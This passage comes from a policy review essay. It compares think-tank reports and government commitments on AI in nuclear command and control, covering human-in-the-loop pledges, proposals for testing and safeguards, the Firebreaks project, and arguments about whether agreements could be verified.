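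The most original part of the NTI report describes how an enemy could use AI to identify thousands of missile crew members through their phones, apps and commercial databases, and deceive, harass or distract them all at once. On New Year's Day 2023, a Ukrainian missile killed 89 Russian soldiers whose phones, according to Moscow, had revealed their position. Panda wants the US programme that vets nuclear personnel for reliability to expand as AI spreads through command systems. The NTI report shows why vetting alone may not be enough. Vetting screens out people with poor judgment or doubtful loyalty, but it doesn't protect a reliable officer from a campaign aimed at them.

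### How specific the recommendations are

The four products recommend similar things in different amounts of detail:

| Subject | NTI | Federation of American Scientists | Saltini | Institute for Security and Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Necessary, but only a first step | No launch authority for AI, and narrow limits on decision aids | Current promises are not enough | Keep operators in the loop and agree on definitions |
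| Testing | Standards for invented training data | Test for false alarms and tampering, and test people and software together | Research to set risk thresholds | War games and certification standards |
| Institutions | A commission created by Congress | Incident reports and regular talks between AI developers and nuclear operators | An EU task force and discussion in treaty meetings | Four working groups |

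The federation came closest to a rule that an official could adopt. It proposes that a tool introduced for a support job, such as maintenance, should not move to a more sensitive one without new review, tests and authorization. Its testing proposal is vaguer, since it lists what to test but sets no limit on false alarms.

Saltini wanted the EU to write a paper on AI for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite Rand's warning about bringing the subject into treaty meetings. But she left the thresholds to future research.

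NTI's main remedy for the new kind of vulnerability it found in nuclear forces is a commission modelled on the one that studied AI for Congress until 2021. It recommends more study of the problem, starting with an expert group of its own. It also wants new offices to bring commercial technology into the nuclear weapons complex quickly, including one modelled on a military space agency whose motto means "Always Faster". The federation's participants worried most consistently about speed. Buying software quickly is different from deciding quickly to launch, but a rushed purchase can mean less testing, which Panda also warns about.

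Other groups have been even vaguer. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) reproduces seven principles from the secretariat of a conference on AI and nuclear and biological security. One of them, that AI must protect human survival, is so general that no government would reject it or be able to tell whether it was complying.

### The Firebreaks project

The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* is an attempt to fix this problem. It calls earlier analyses of specific recommendations "tentative and scattershot", a description that fits parts of the network's own earlier brief. The Arms Control Association leads the work, and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California is also a partner.

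The partners plan to ask specialists in AI policy and nuclear operations for a list of specific safeguards. They will then use tabletop exercises, in which players talk through a crisis, to test whether these suit the United States. Finally, experts on other nuclear-armed countries will judge whether the same measures could work there. This is a better method than a single workshop because an exercise can show that a sensible-sounding rule fails under pressure, although if every safeguard passes, the exercises were probably too easy.

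The Arms Control Association has meanwhile been promoting the subject in public. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech to the Nobel laureates' meeting in Italy in July, Kimball said that fast software could weaken human oversight of nuclear plans as well as of launch decisions. He quoted the head of US Strategic Command, who had said in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission. The meeting was organized separately from Firebreaks, so the speech is evidence of the association's interest rather than a result of Firebreaks.

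The association's briefing at the National Press Club in Washington on 11 September had almost the same title as the project and was probably connected with it. The main speaker was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argued that the worst risks may come from software that shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions, rather than from giving AI authority over weapons. His 2025 article for the Arms Control Association concluded that a review of AI in nuclear command should also cover conventional weapons, sensors and intelligence systems. That makes the job much larger, and firebreaks that covered only NC3 would miss many of the risks he describes.

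That month, the Arms Control Association's editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* called for a formal commitment to human control, ideally in a binding agreement, and for technical talks on automated "firebreaks". Many earlier reports proposed a similar commitment. The project could add something new on the technical safeguards if the partners say exactly which software should stop, when, and who could restart it.

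### Repetition and shared contributors

Many publications in the field cover the same topics. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin reports that a chatbot search in February 2025 for works since 2022 on AI and nuclear weapons returned several hundred hits. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, published *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) a month before the NTI report appeared. Its chapters cover nearly the whole subject: AI in NC3, the survival of nuclear forces, AI in non-nuclear weapons, human control, principles, transparency and the choice of forum.

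Some of the same people also appear repeatedly. NTI interviewed Lin, Rand and an "Alice Santini" of the Institute for Security and Technology, presumably Saltini. NTI lists Rand at the Berkeley lab that is now a partner in Firebreaks. At the September briefing, Shanahan thanked a fellow speaker called Herb, who was probably Lin. The several reports that agree human control is not enough are therefore not independent findings.

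More reports from this group won't necessarily correct its mistakes. In the ChinaTalk podcast interview *Nukes and AI*, former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi said he couldn't keep up with an AI specialist on what AI could do for his own field. He thought the same was largely true of many nuclear and non-proliferation specialists now working on AI.

Some repetition is still worthwhile, because Saltini wrote for European diplomats and NTI for the US Congress, and neither audience is likely to read the other's report. But carefully designed tests and exercises would add more than another survey of the risks.

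### Lin's objection to agreements

Lin's article in the Texas National Security Review is the main dissent from negotiated limits. He thinks nobody could verify them, and recommends that governments limit themselves instead. He also sees good uses for AI in planning and maintenance, and in strengthening human oversight.

The others largely accept his point about verification. Saltini says there is no simple way to verify a promise that humans will make nuclear decisions, and the Institute for Security and Technology found no credible system for certifying or verifying AI in military systems. They differ more about what to do next. The Arms Control Association's editorial still presents a binding agreement as the ideal, while the federation prefers small steps, such as shared definitions and red lines.

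Lin's approach works best against accidents. The United States would gain from preventing its own false alarms even if Russia did nothing about Russian ones. Self-restraint is much less attractive when AI offers a military advantage. Vaddi gives the example of software that finds missile submarines. Every country wants its own submarines to stay hidden, but in a nuclear war the United States would also want to find its enemy's. It would be unlikely to give up that ability alone, and without verification it would have trouble trusting a rival's promise to abandon it.

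Chris McGuire, who worked on AI at the White House and appeared with Vaddi, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to improve warning and detection greatly. His criticism applies more to some public campaigning than to these reports, because the federation explicitly supports lower-risk uses and Saltini sees benefits in narrow tasks with human oversight and backups. They disagree with him mainly about how much testing AI needs before it goes into a warning system.

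### What governments have promised

Most of the official commitments are about keeping a human in control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the main ones:

| Date | Government | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
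| October 2022 | United States | A human in the loop for such actions, in its Nuclear Posture Review |
| November 2024 | United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Fiscal 2025 defence act | US Congress | AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision |
| February 2026 | India | Human control over nuclear decisions |
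| May 2026 | United States | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions |

The Biden–Xi statement would allow the arrangement Lin describes, in which a leader decides using only information from software. The 2022 wording is stricter because it also covers the actions that inform the decision, but it does not specify how much of a briefing a person must write or check.

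In Section 1638 of the defence act, Congress addressed a later stage by setting out the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's orders. Vaddi thinks this could mean that both the president and a commander in the field must approve a strike. He adds that the section also encourages using AI to combine information from sensors and intelligence, provided that this does not create new risks for strategic forces.

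The United Nations General Assembly's resolution 79/239 deals with military AI in general. Among the governments that sent in comments, Pakistan urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse human control over nuclear use. Russia called human control of AI weapons an important constraint, but opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because it has no clear legal definition. Russia's opposition is an obstacle to extending a US–Chinese definition of the phrase to Russia.

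At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, governments mostly restated their own positions. In their national reports, the United States and Russia both promised a human role in nuclear decisions, and France cited the 2022 commitment. As Perry World House notes, the conference ended without a joint document, so it made no collective commitment on AI.

Trump and Xi returned to the subject in September 2026, shortly after Shanahan said he hoped their meeting would turn the 2024 principle into concrete measures. War on the Rocks reports that China's account of the meeting included a statement that AI must stay under human control, which is broader than the 2024 principle but no more precise. The two governments agreed to hold talks that could address the details.

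### Who influenced the promises

McGuire says he suggested the American pledge while at the White House in mid-2021. He remembers Defense Department officials finding the idea weird, and says it slipped into the 2022 review almost because they "had bigger fish to fry".

He had previously worked for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a government body led by Eric Schmidt. Its 2021 report recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar promises from Russia and China. Shaw and his colleagues at NTI also credit the commission. Their account is fairly persuasive because NTI had published its own paper on AI in nuclear weapons that year and had good reason to claim some of the influence for itself.

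McGuire is still one participant recalling his own success. In the same interview, Vaddi gets the order of events slightly wrong. He says Britain and France adopted the pledge after the American review, but both had published their commitments months earlier. McGuire may well have proposed the American wording, but he can't show that nobody else had the idea.

Outside researchers could have helped in less visible ways. Vaddi says think tanks and academics had been discussing AI and nuclear weapons for a few years by 2022. Jill Hruby, who co-wrote NTI's 2021 paper, then ran the National Nuclear Security Administration under Biden. She could influence policy from that position, but neither McGuire nor Vaddi mentions her or NTI. If Defense Department officials really found the idea strange in 2021, the earlier research had not reached everyone who needed to know about it.

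The most likely outside influence on the Biden–Xi statement is the unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times says the dialogue helps inform official discussions. The dialogue may have made Chinese officials more comfortable with the subject, but Vaddi attributes the statement to about two years of work by the US government. He does not say who proposed Section 1638.

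The reports published since February 2025 came too late to affect any of these three commitments. They could have influenced the American report of May 2026, but its wording closely follows the 2022 review, so officials may have copied that instead. Better evidence of influence would be a new rule that matches a specific proposal, such as the federation's idea of requiring new authorization before a support tool is used for a more sensitive task.

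The best evidence of disarmament politics changing an AI pledge comes from the US declaration on responsible military AI. The first version, issued in February 2023, included human control over nuclear use, but the United States dropped that clause from the revised version in November. Saltini reports, citing confidential sources in the US government, that officials did so to win more signatures. Some countries, including members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, feared that any language on how to use the weapons would make them seem legitimate. By September 2024, 55 countries had endorsed the declaration.
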